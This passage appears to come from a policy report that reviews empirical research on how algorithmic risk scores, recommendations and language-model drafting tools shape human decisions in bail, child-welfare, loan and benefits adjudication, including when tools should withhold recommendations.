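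Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing readers the higher one raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score shown hardly affected the readers' decisions, and that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point.

Only about 4% of these applicants got in when readers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment cannot rule out an effect of that size, but it does rule out deference so strong that the score determines the result.

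Lee and colleagues point out that the readers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it but discounted small differences. The university presented the score as a rough signal for allocating attention and set no threshold. A benefits agency that turned the same score into "grant" or "deny" could not expect its examiners to be as indifferent, especially if they had to justify overriding it.

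### How a risk score changes what people weigh

A tool can also change a decision by changing how much one consideration counts. In a detention case, an official has to weigh the risk that someone will flee against that person's liberty. A score that describes only the risk might lead the official to give that risk more weight, even if their estimate of it stays the same.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to detect this, with 2,140 Americans recruited online. Half made decisions about bail and half about government loans for home improvements, where the risk of default has to be weighed against the aim of helping people on low incomes. Some participants saw a risk score, in steps of 10%, and others did not. The score came with a general description of the tool,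 but no reasons for the individual case and no recommended action.

The difficulty is to separate a changed estimate of risk from a changed attitude to it. If Green and Chen had asked everyone to estimate the risk before deciding, the question itself would have drawn attention to risk. So they had a quarter of the participants estimate risks and the rest make decisions. They took the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the deciders perceived, using estimates made with the score for decisions made with the score. They then fitted this equation:

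log-odds of detention or refusal = *a* + *br* + *s*(*c* + *dr*)

*r* is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, and *s* is 1 if participants saw the score and 0 if they did not. If the score only informs people, *c* and *d* should both be zero. A positive *c* means that seeing the score increases refusals even at zero perceived risk, and a positive *d* means that it increases the effect of each extra unit of risk. The table shows what the fitted equations imply.

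| | Perceived risk | Detained or refused, no score | Detained or refused, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Bail | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Loans | 30% | 9% | 19% |
| Loans | 50% | 24% | 46% |

In the bail cases, the score made people more lenient towards defendants whose risk they put below about 42% and harsher towards those they put above it. A strict rule would release everyone below some cut-off and detain everyone above it, and the score moved decisions some way towards that pattern. People also gave less weight to other considerations. Green and Chen estimate that this change in how people weighed risk widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants by 1.9 percentage points, although it lowered detention for both groups.

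In the loan cases, participants became stricter at almost every level of risk, but their decisions did not depend significantly more on differences in risk than before. Green and Chen calculate that refusals would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only participants' estimates of risk. In their simulation of what participants actually did, refusals rose to 23.2%.

The apparent caution in the loan result may partly be inattention. The people who estimated risks earned a bonus for accuracy, and their average estimate fell from 38.5% to 24.3% when they saw the score. The people who made decisions had no such incentive. If they paid less attention to the score, they would have kept refusing about as many loans as before, and the equation would have made them look more averse to risk. They did not ignore the score completely, because decisions about individual applicants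 changed along with the estimates for them. The bail result is less exposed to this problem, since the average estimate there fell by less than two points.

Participants did not seem to notice this shift. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. An agency therefore could not detect such a shift by asking its staff how they use a tool.

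### Caseworkers who had reasons to disagree

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied how teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports. A randomly chosen subset of the reports went to teams with a tool that scored, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years. These teams discussed each report and reached an initial view before opening the score.

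Eiermann and colleagues found no association between higher scores and more investigations, so the teams do not seem to have treated the score as a rule. Caseworkers dismissed scores in the middle of the range as useless and welcomed scores that matched their own judgement. They changed their decision after seeing the score in only two cases, with scores of 16 and 20, both times from closing the report to taking it further. In the wider trial, teams that saw scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. This resembles the caution in Green and Chen's loan cases but is weaker, possibly because the teams saw the score last.

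The caseworkers had also learned in training that the tool used past records and took no account of the current report. When they disagreed with a score, they used this knowledge to explain it away. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the concerns came "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Nobody criticised a score that matched the team's view, although it had the same limitations.

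Decision-makers can therefore use readily available reasons to justify overriding a recommendation as well as accepting it. Experienced staff who had already formed a view picked out the facts about the tool that supported that view. Some of these supposed facts were wrong. For example, caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

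The study cannot establish whether the teams were right to reject the scores. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that child-welfare hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Staff can apparently catch some errors without an explanation if they have other information about the family.

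### Which explanations moved decisions

Of the types of explanation covered here, only written reasons made people follow a tool more often, and they did not help people reject its errors. The evidence comes from general experiments, and the effects are small. This evidence supports the second hypothesis for people who have no firm view of the case. For officials who do have one, the police and child-welfare studies suggest that how well the output fits their view matters more than the explanation.

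| Type of explanation | Who took part | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Factors or written reasons | Participants in general experiments; Dutch police officers | More agreement in the general experiments; no significant change in officers' trust |
| Counterfactual | Eight US judges | No change once the judges understood it |
| Statement of low accuracy | Lay people with jury experience | No change in bail decisions |
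| Warning in the court's words | Lay people with jury experience | Changed estimates of risk, but not bail decisions |
| Graphical warning with feedback and payment | Lay people with jury experience | Less agreement, mainly where the tool was closer to the truth |
| Links to evidence | Participants in a general experiment | Use of evidence went with lower trust; cause unknown |

None of these studies measured rule-following directly, and agreement with a tool is a poor measure of it. The steeper curve in Green and Chen's bail cases is the closest evidence, but participants saw a score with no explanation, so the curve shows only the effect of the prediction.

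A direct test would use pairs of claims that have the same inputs to the tool but differ in a legally relevant fact that it cannot read. One version of the knee claim might include a letter from a shipmate who saw the fall, and the other would not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that examiners without the tool grant 60% of the claims with the letter and 40% of those without it, a gap of 20 points. If the gap shrinks to 12 points when they see a recommendation, they are giving less weight to the letter. If adding an explanation shrinks it further, to 5 points, the explanation has pushed them towards the rule. If the gap instead widens to 18 points, the explanation has moved them most of the way back to their own judgement.

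## When should a tool give no recommendation?

Explanations did little to help people reject a tool's mistakes. An agency could instead show adjudicators fewer recommendations. The tool would still score every file, but in some cases the adjudicator would decide without seeing its output.

Giving no recommendation in a particular case is different from removing one of the options a tool can recommend. After ICE removed "release" from its detention tool's options, an officer who wanted to release someone usually had to override a recommendation. Officers don't have to do that in cases where the tool gives no recommendation. ICE's tool also gave none in the cases it left for a "supervisor to determine", although supervisors still saw the risk levels. An agency can withhold the risk levels too.

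### How a recommendation can make decisions worse

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a model of when silence helps. In the January 2024 version, applied to a benefit claim, it works like this:

1. The agency decides how the tool will turn a file into "grant" or "deny".
2. The tool and the adjudicator share some facts about the claim, but each also has private information. The adjudicator may have heard the claimant speak, while the tool draws on patterns in thousands of past claims.
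3. The adjudicator sees the recommendation, revises her estimate of whether the claim is valid, and decides.
4. She wants the correct result, as the agency does, but she pays an extra personal cost if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong.

A recommendation improves the decision-maker's estimate, which helps the agency. But the cost of deviating from it makes her demand more certainty before she does so, and she sometimes follows the tool when her own information points the other way. McLaughlin and Spiess call this over-adherence. They prove that a higher deviation cost makes her follow the tool at least as often and never improves her decisions. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none.

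Over-adherence matters most in hard cases. An adjudicator who is certain of the answer does not fear being wrong, so the extra penalty for making a mistake against the tool's recommendation does not affect her.

McLaughlin and Spiess assume the deviation cost rather than measure it. They suggest it could come from audits and blame, or from loss aversion. Albright's evidence from Kentucky makes audits and blame a plausible source. A loss-averse adjudicator would compare her result with what would have happened if she had followed the tool, and would feel a loss more than an equal gain.

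### An illustration with numbers

The following example is simplified and uses invented numbers. In it, the adjudicator incurs the same penalty for every override, whereas in McLaughlin and Spiess's model she incurs one only for overrides that prove wrong.

Suppose an adjudicator believes that a claim is valid with probability *q*, and that refusing a valid claim and granting an invalid one each cost 1. If she decides unaided, refusing has an expected cost of *q* and granting has an expected cost of 1 − *q*. She therefore grants when *q* is above 0.5. If the tool recommends "deny" and departing from it costs *c*, granting costs 1 − *q* + *c*, so she grants only when

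*q* > (1 + *c*)/2.

With *c* = 0.2, she grants a claim only if *q* is above 0.6, so she refuses claims with *q* between 0.5 and 0.6 even though they are probably valid. If 100 claims each have a 55% chance of being valid, she wrongly refuses about 55 of them. If she granted them all, she would wrongly grant about 45.

If she instead incurs an extra cost *d* only when a grant proves wrong, as in the original model, she grants when *q* is above (1 + *d*)/(2 + *d*). A cost of 0.5 gives the same threshold of 0.6. The two versions differ more when costs are high. A flat cost of 1 or more stops her from overriding "deny" even when she is certain the claim is valid, but a cost that applies only to mistakes never stops her in that case. A long override form is closer to a flat cost, and blame is closer to a cost for mistakes. The form may therefore do more than blame to suppress the overrides that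 an agency should most want.

When the tool gives no recommendation, the adjudicator's threshold returns to 0.5, but she also loses any information the recommendation would have given her. Suppose she reads 100 claims and correctly judges each to have a 60% chance of being valid. The table compares a weak tool and a strong one, with a flat penalty of 0.2 for deviating from the recommendation.

| | Weak tool | Strong tool |
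|---|---|---|
| Valid claims with a "deny" recommendation | 24 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Invalid claims with a "deny" recommendation | 20 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Chance that a claim is valid after "deny" | 55% | 27% |
| Mistakes when she sees the recommendations | 44 | 20 |
| Mistakes when the tool is silent | 40 | 40 |

The weak tool's "deny" lowers her estimate only from 60% to 55%. That drop doesn't justify refusing a claim, but 55% is below her new threshold, so she refuses. Withholding the weak tool's recommendation therefore prevents four mistakes, whereas withholding the strong tool's recommendation adds 20, because its "deny" is usually right.

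If overriding took no extra effort and carried no risk of blame, she would make 40 mistakes with the weak tool and 20 with the strong one, so showing the recommendation would never lead to more mistakes than withholding it. An agency that can shorten its override form or stop penalising reasonable overrides should therefore try that first. Withholding the recommendation is more useful when the agency cannot remove these deterrents, for instance because the blame comes from outside.

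### Where the model puts the silence

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if a tool can recommend either action or give no recommendation, the agency can always find a policy that does at least as well as both the adjudicator alone and the tool alone. They assume that the adjudicator faces a penalty for going against a recommendation but none when the tool gives no recommendation, that she otherwise shares the agency's aims, and that she interprets each output correctly.

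This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agency can meet it without choosing which cases get a recommendation. If the tool never gives one, the adjudicator decides as she would alone. If it always recommends the decision it would have made itself, the result is at least as good as the tool alone, because in the model she departs from a recommendation only when that looks better even after the deviation cost. The better of these two policies already satisfies the guarantee. The theorem doesn't show how much an agency would gain by giving recommendations in some cases and not in others.

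A second result describes when the tool should give no recommendation. The tool should recommend "grant" when its estimated risk of an invalid claim is low, "deny" when it is high, and nothing in between. This result needs stronger assumptions than the first. Apart from the facts they share, the tool's information and the adjudicator's must be independent, and each one's private information must be reducible to a single number that is higher when the claim is more likely to be invalid. The probabilities must also change smoothly, there must be a single best pair of cut-offs, and the deviation cost must be small. Under these assumptions, the agency should raise the cut-off for "deny" as the cost of overriding "deny" rises, and lower the cut-off for "grant" as the cost of overriding "grant" rises. Each change makes the tool give that recommendation less often.

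In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, where decision-makers face no penalty for deviating from a recommendation, the tool should give no recommendation for the middle third of its scores. This helps because three possible outputs convey more information than two. An agency that added a no-recommendation option and saw better decisions therefore could not conclude that its staff had stopped following recommendations too closely.

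Withholding a recommendation is also less useful when the adjudicator has little information that the tool lacks. A claims examiner who reads the same documents as the tool may have little such information, unless she can read handwriting that the tool cannot or knows how a particular clinic keeps its records. An administrative law judge who has questioned the claimant at a hearing will often have more.

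Under the model, an agency that already displays a numerical score should not add an explicit recommendation, because the label discourages adjudicators from departing from it without giving them any new information. Adjudicators may still treat a high score as a recommendation. Withholding the score as well only removes information, but in one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, withholding scores in a narrow band around the cut-off still improves decisions.

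### Designing for the adjudicator's mistakes

In a later paper, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) no longer assume a particular reason for following a tool. They ask what a person would decide in the same case after each possible output, which for a benefit claim would be "deny", no recommendation or "grant". They assume that a recommendation can only move the person towards the recommended action. For any given tool, the agency then needs to know only what the person would decide without a recommendation and whether the person would comply with one.

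A tool's recommendations are most useful where examiners tend to be wrong and would accept correction. The tool may be more accurate than examiners on some type of claim, but its recommendations will achieve nothing there if examiners ignore them. Deciding when to give a recommendation therefore differs from assigning each case to whichever of the two, examiner or tool, usually decides such cases better. To find the cases where recommendations would help most, an agency needs data on its examiners' mistakes as well as on which claims were valid.

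Most agencies would have data only on past decisions that staff made without the tool. For that situation, McLaughlin and Spiess derive rules that give the best worst-case result, assuming that people are more likely to comply where they decide badly on their own. This assumption may be too optimistic for adjudication. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the tool when they overrode it, which means many rejected its advice where they needed it.

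McLaughlin and Spiess also ran an online experiment in which people made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. The participants knew each applicant's intended job, the algorithm had data on the applicant's personality type, and a good decision depended on both. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would comply only when they were uncertain. People who used it made better decisions than unaided people or any algorithm alone. Few real files divide the information so neatly between person and algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues (2021) in which people and algorithms together outperformed either alone in only 16 of the 53 articles that compared all three.

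### Would silence have helped the Dane County judge?

Researchers can use the randomised bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, to estimate when a recommendation would have improved a real judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge alone, the judge with the Public Safety Assessment, and the tool alone. In their main analysis, they counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released without it, and releasing someone without cash bail who then committed a new crime.

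As in Angelova and colleagues' study, nobody can observe the first kind of mistake directly. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the random assignment to estimate how much the tool changes the number of these mistakes, though not their total. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants would commit no new crime if released without cash. The researchers cannot see that number, but apart from chance it should be the same whether or not the judge saw the tool's output. If the judge releases 58 of those 75 without cash when the output is not shown, and 60 when it is, the tool has prevented two unnecessary demands for cash.

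Showing the recommendations made no significant difference to either kind of mistake. This is an interim result, based on about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial.

The comparison with the tool alone is less direct, because the tool never decided a case. In the 943 cases where the judge saw no output, the judge released 195 people without cash when the tool recommended demanding it, and researchers know what those people did next. In 89 others, the judge demanded cash when the tool recommended release without it, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if no cash had been demanded. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculate a range that covers every way those defendants might have behaved. They find that following the tool alone would have meant demanding cash unnecessarily much more often than the judge did.

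It is less clear that the tool alone would have been worse overall. The judge alone is clearly preferable only if we consider an unnecessary demand for cash at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. If we weigh the two mistakes equally, the result is inconclusive. The tool also recommended cash in 36% of the 943 cases, while the judge demanded it in 25%. Some of the tool's unnecessary cash recommendations may therefore come from the cut-off the county chose, which it could change, rather than from poor predictions. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing their tool with judges at equal release rates.

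Ben-Michael and colleagues then searched for the best rule for when to show the judge a recommendation. Under the rule they found, the judge sees one only when the tool flags a risk of violent crime and its other two risk scores are relatively high. The tool flagged that risk in about 300 of the 1,891 cases, so the judge would have seen no recommendation in at least five out of six cases.

The estimated gain is about one fewer mistake per 100 cases, compared with never showing a recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues stress that this is small, and it may shrink in new cases because they chose the rule for its fit to these data. The trial provides stronger evidence that recommendations hardly affected the judge's accuracy than that withholding them improved it.

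The trial also does not test McLaughlin and Spiess's advice to give no recommendation in medium-risk cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues considered only rules that move in one direction as risk rises, so they could not have found a rule that gives recommendations in low-risk and high-risk cases but not in those between.

To learn which claims to leave without a recommendation, a benefits agency could run a trial similar to the one on bail decisions. It could measure mistakes by having experienced adjudicators decide a sample of the claims again. The agency can't rely on the bail results for this, because they come from one judge deciding a different kind of case.

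### How silence affects the remaining recommendations

When a tool gives no recommendation in one case, people may also treat its advice differently in the next. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 455 participants each made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. They answered first, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. They never learned whether they had been right.

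Some participants received advice on every decision. The others saw only "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four. The researchers had told this group that the system would give advice when it was likely to help. Everyone received sound advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often participants switched to the recommended answer on those two.

| Participants | Advice on every decision | Silence on two earlier decisions |
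|---|---|---|
| The 115 who rated their own financial expertise highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Occasional silence affected self-rated experts and less confident participants differently. The difference is statistically significant, but the small fall among the less confident participants could be due to chance. Among self-rated experts, silence seems mainly to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. With occasional silence, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%.

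Wolczynski and colleagues think that self-rated experts tire of comparing their own judgement with the system's. These participants did report less mental effort when the system sometimes gave no recommendation. But in the researchers' analysis, the lower effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of a 15-point rise in acceptance, so most of the rise remains unexplained.

The comparison may explain some of this result. When one group received no recommendation, the other received a recommendation to choose a particular good option, even if the participant had already chosen an equally good one. Some of the constant advice therefore contradicted participants needlessly. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that this disagreement put people off, but the group that received constant advice included so few self-rated experts that they could easily have missed a modest effect.

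Experienced examiners probably resemble the confident participants more than the others, although the experiment lasted only about 15 minutes and no participant was deciding another person's claim. If the result applies to examiners, withholding recommendations in some cases would let them decide those cases without the tool's influence, but would make them more likely to follow the tool in the rest. Following the tool more often did no harm in the experiment because all of its advice was sound, but at an agency it would also lead examiners to accept more of the tool's mistakes.

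Raji and Liu's model implies the opposite, that people respond less to a tool they see on fewer of their cases. Noti and Chen (2023), as summarised by McLaughlin and Spiess, found that people relied more on advice when a system withheld some of it, which fits the result for self-rated experts. An agency would have to test how its own staff respond. The agreement rate would be a poor measure, because if the tool gives no recommendation on the hardest claims, agreement on the remaining claims will rise even if no examiner changes how she decides.

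### Silence as a signal

An examiner who knows that the tool scores every file may wonder why one has no recommendation. The rule for withholding recommendations determines what she can infer.

Suppose that 60 of 100 claims are valid and that the tool either recommends "deny" or makes no recommendation. It recommends "deny" for 30 claims, of which 6 are valid. That leaves 54 valid claims among the other 70, or 77%. An examiner who understands the system should therefore treat the lack of a recommendation as evidence for the claim. If her supervisor reasons the same way, she may have to justify refusing such a claim, much as she would if the tool had recommended granting it.

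McLaughlin and Spiess's main result on silence assumes that there is no deviation cost when a tool gives no recommendation, but they note that this may be unrealistic when people can infer from a withheld score that the risk is especially high or low. Their later paper also distinguishes between what people decide when a tool gives no recommendation and what they decide without a tool.

The same distinction weakens the Dane County estimate. During the trial, the researchers withheld output at random, so the judge could infer nothing from its absence. If the county adopted the estimated best rule, the judge would soon learn that a recommendation appears only for defendants with high risk scores. The judge would then infer a defendant's risk from whether a recommendation appeared, and the trial cannot show how that would affect the judge's decisions.

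If a tool gives no recommendation only when scores are near the cut-off, examiners may conclude that those claims are doubtful. A rater at the Department of Veterans Affairs who denied a claim because of that doubt would be making a legal mistake. A veteran needs only evidence at least as strong as the evidence against the claim, a standard that helps veterans most in close cases.

Agencies could tell staff what it means when the tool gives no recommendation. Wolczynski and colleagues, who tested their instructions on 360 people before the experiment, warn that without an explanation users may think the tool has failed or is withholding recommendations arbitrarily. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it. An explanation can also create a signal the agency wants to avoid, because staff who learn that the tool withholds recommendations on close claims will know that any claim without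 one is close.

An agency could test whether examiners read meaning into a missing recommendation by giving the same files to examiners who have the tool and to examiners who have never used it. If the two groups decide differently on files for which the tool gives no recommendation, its absence is affecting decisions. The agency could also withhold recommendations at random on some clear cases, so that examiners could infer less from a missing one. Examiners would lose some useful recommendations, but the agency would have a continuing sample of decisions made without them. Habits learned from the tool would still affect those decisions, so they would be an imperfect baseline.

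### Do like cases still get like treatment?

Suppose an examiner thinks each of two claims has a 55% chance of being valid. The tool recommends "deny" for one and makes no recommendation for the other. With the deviation cost of 0.2 from the earlier illustration, she denies the first claim and grants the second, even though she considers them equally strong.

In a trial in Dane County, researchers randomly chose whether to show a judge the tool's recommendation for each defendant. The judge demanded cash bail more often when a recommendation to do so was visible. For about eight in every 100 defendants with that recommendation, the outcome depended on whether the judge was shown it. A trial can justify this for a limited time, because otherwise nobody would learn whether showing the recommendation is better than withholding it. A permanent policy of withholding recommendations at random would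 be harder to defend to a defendant who had to post cash as a result.

Recommending "deny" for both claims would restore equal treatment, but the examiner would then refuse two claims that are probably valid. Equal treatment alone therefore does not justify recommending an action in every case. A difference in treatment is easier to justify if the tool gives no recommendation because it cannot read an important document than if it gives none by chance.

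Even a sensible rule for withholding recommendations can affect some groups more than others. Veterans with old, handwritten or private medical records might get no recommendation more often than those with complete electronic files. This would help those for whom the tool would have wrongly recommended "deny", but those for whom it would have recommended "grant" might lose a quick approval. To check for these effects, an agency could compare error rates and waiting times across groups, with and without a recommendation. Comparing only how often each group gets no recommendation would not show whether the rule helped or harmed them.

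The outcome also depends more on who decides when the tool gives no recommendation. If one examiner puts a claim's chance of being valid at 45% and another puts it at 55%, both will refuse it when the tool recommends "deny". Without a recommendation, the second examiner will grant it. Withholding the recommendation therefore moves the decision from something like a rule back towards a standard, which restores individual judgement and the inconsistency that comes with it.

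Wolczynski and colleagues recommend that a tool give selective advice to confident, experienced users and constant advice to those who depend on guidance. This may be good design for a personal-finance adviser, whose users bear the results of their own choices. In a benefits office, however, a claimant's chances could then depend on the examiner's rating of her own expertise in a questionnaire.

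## What changes when the assistant is a language model?

Language models can summarise a file, list questions for a claimant or draft the decision itself. Even if a model never recommends an outcome, it can affect the decision by writing the text the adjudicator works from. Raters at the Department of Veterans Affairs already work with machine-generated summaries.

### How text can steer a decision

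Suppose a care-home aide quits her job and claims unemployment benefit. Most of her statement is about a cut in her hours, but she mentions in passing that she was often the only aide on duty at night. She qualifies only if she left through no fault of her own, so the adjudicator has to find out whether the staffing was bad enough to justify quitting.

A model might summarise the aide's statement as "Claimant resigned after a cut in hours." That is true, but an adjudicator who relies on it will not think about safety. The adjudicator can repair this omission by reading the original statement. A gap in a list of questions is harder to repair, because if nobody asks the aide about the night shifts, she may never describe them, and rereading the file will not reveal what she would have said. A draft decision can also determine which question the adjudicator considers. If it begins "The issue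 is whether the claimant resigned voluntarily", a denial follows almost automatically, because she did. The outcome is still open if the stated issue is whether she had good reason to resign.

Wording can sway even experienced adjudicators. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which framing and anchoring (the pull of a number or idea that comes first) influenced decisions. That research predates language models, so it is not evidence that a model's summaries sway judges.

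A summary or a list of questions does not recommend an outcome, so an agency cannot calculate how often adjudicators agree with it. Researchers instead have to compare what adjudicators do with and without the text.

### The Colorado unemployment trial

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues made this comparison with staff of the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which decides the state's unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer give different accounts of why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them follow-up questions. This can take weeks, and many adjudicators keep private banks of questions that they copy, paste and edit.

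The researchers built a tool with two parts. The first suggested topics to follow up, such as "accusation of falling asleep on night shift". The adjudicator chose among these topics and could add instructions, and the second part drafted questions for the adjudicator to edit, delete or add to. Both parts used a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, a small model by 2026 standards, because claimants' data could not leave the agency's systems. The researchers trained the second part on 46,000 examples based on questions from adjudicators whom managers had identified as among the most experienced, after a larger model had tidied the wording. The tool therefore passed on these adjudicators' habits to everyone who used it.

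Eight adjudicators worked on 200 real past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Each adjudicator switched between the two conditions every week, with the starting condition chosen at random. Together they produced 788 draft questionnaires. For comparison, the researchers added questionnaires that the model had drafted alone and the ones the agency had originally sent.

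Six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers then saw pairs of drafts for the same claim and chose the one they would rather send. They did not know whether a person or the model had written each draft. They made 1,598 comparisons, and the table shows the main ones.

| Drafts compared | Number of comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool, adjudicator alone | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
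| Model alone, questionnaire originally sent | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
| Adjudicator alone, questionnaire originally sent | 105 | Adjudicator 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) |
| Adjudicator with tool, model alone | 202 | Strongly favoured the adjudicator with the tool (p < 0.001) |

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and six said they would use it regularly, though only half thought it saved time. On average, it saved them four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be due to chance. It sped up some claims that were already quick, but on complex claims the adjudicators spent the time they had saved on editing the draft. They asked slightly more questions with the tool (4.3 on average, up from 3.8) but were no more likely to send any.

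Adjudicators without the tool also did much better than the old questionnaires, so something else about the trial must have improved their work. Colorado would have seen the tool as a success if it had relied on staff opinion and comparison with old files. Magesh and colleagues suggest that participants may have been unusually skilled, benefited from having no backlog and a clearer screen, or taken more care because researchers were studying them. The model's own advantage over the old questionnaires is less certain than the paper's phrase "significantly outperformed" implies, because its p-value of 0.1 does not meet the usual 5% threshold.

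Magesh and colleagues expect the tool to help more when claims surge and agencies hire many inexperienced staff. This is plausible, but the trial took place without such a surge and mostly with experienced adjudicators.

### Did the tool make adjudicators more alike?

The trial offers some evidence that the tool narrowed differences between adjudicators. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Without the tool, reviewers strongly preferred other adjudicators' questionnaires to those from these two, but with it that preference disappeared. Reviewers also strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with the tool to ones written without it (96 comparisons, p < 0.001). The tool made no detectable difference for the five other adjudicators in this analysis.

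This evidence is weak because it comes from two adjudicators. The researchers also grouped adjudicators by what they said after using the tool, so these two already felt it had worked for them. Ninety-six comparisons can show that their work improved, but provide little evidence that another struggling adjudicator's would. Nobody in the trial went on to decide the claims, so the trial cannot show whether better questions would make adjudicators grant and deny benefits more consistently.

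Adjudicators sent the model's draft unedited 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. Magesh and colleagues conclude that there was little sign of automation bias or algorithm aversion. The editing was worthwhile, since reviewers preferred the edited drafts. But an adjudicator could reword every question about the care-home aide's hours and still not ask about the night shifts, because the model had not listed them. Measuring how much text changed would not reveal that omission. Researchers could instead compare which topics adjudicators covered with and without the tool, or include some claims where the model was known to miss the decisive fact.

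### A rule, a standard and a sympathetic victim

An agency might also ask a model to draft the decision itself. It then matters how the model treats a case in which the legal rule and the person's circumstances favor different outcomes. The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in which federal judges decided a private lawsuit.

Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A driver had badly injured his passenger, and a court had put her pain, suffering and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law, as presented to the judges, capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap.

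Some judges had to imagine that they sat in Wyoming, where a rule requires courts to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others had to imagine that they sat in South Dakota, where courts follow a standard and use the law of whichever state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took this to be the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They also varied which state was the scene of the accident and which was home, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic (for example, a paramedic rather than a drug dealer).

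The table shows the correct answer under these assumptions and roughly how many judges gave it, calculated from published differences between the judges and GPT-5.

| | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law, damages capped: 67% | Nebraska law, no cap: 88% |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law, no cap: 64% | Kansas law, damages capped: 26% |

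Each figure is a simple average of the two sympathy versions, and the groups were small. Across all 61 judges, 52% gave the answer that was scored as correct. Sympathy for either party had no significant effect, but the judges seemed reluctant to cap the damages, especially under the standard.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-5, running each of the eight versions 25 times. The model gave the correct answer in all 200 runs, and its written opinions contained no legal errors. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%.

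Posner and Saran doubt that all the judges' departures were mistakes. The South Dakota standard lists several considerations, including where the injury happened, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centred. A judge who gave the most weight to the place of the accident may have been using the freedom the standard allows. If so, GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota is better read as a sign that it applied the standard as a rule, since it treated one consideration as decisive in all 100 runs.

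Running one model 25 times is more like asking one judge 25 times than asking 25 judges, so some uniformity is expected. But an agency that gave all its adjudicators the same model would get that uniformity too.

We can infer little about claims examiners from the percentage of judges who followed the law, because examiners apply the same few provisions every day. The results for the models are more relevant, because an agency could use the same models and many of its decisions also depend on standards.

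### Older models and different prompts

The newest models that Posner and Saran tested followed the law most strictly. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, o4-mini in 79% and Llama 4 Maverick in 75%. GPT-4o and both Llama 4 models showed some of the judges' reluctance to cap damages, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed none.

GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. It was right every time under the standard and wrong every time under the rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived. An agency that tested such a model only for consistency would have rated it highly.

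In an experiment based on a war-crimes appeal, Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, found that GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was. Sympathy did influence the 31 federal judges who had decided the same case, but Posner and Saran could not prompt GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. Prompts also made little difference to GPT-5 in a later experiment. Posner and Saran told it that it was taking part in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy directly, but it still followed the law in every run.

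Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found that one kind of instruction matters a great deal. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, decided short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular circumstances.

Katz and Zamir found that people balanced legal rules and justice, but the models did not. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When told to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models'. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy for the litigants or to predict a judge's decision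 instead of making their own, but they remained far more rigid than people.

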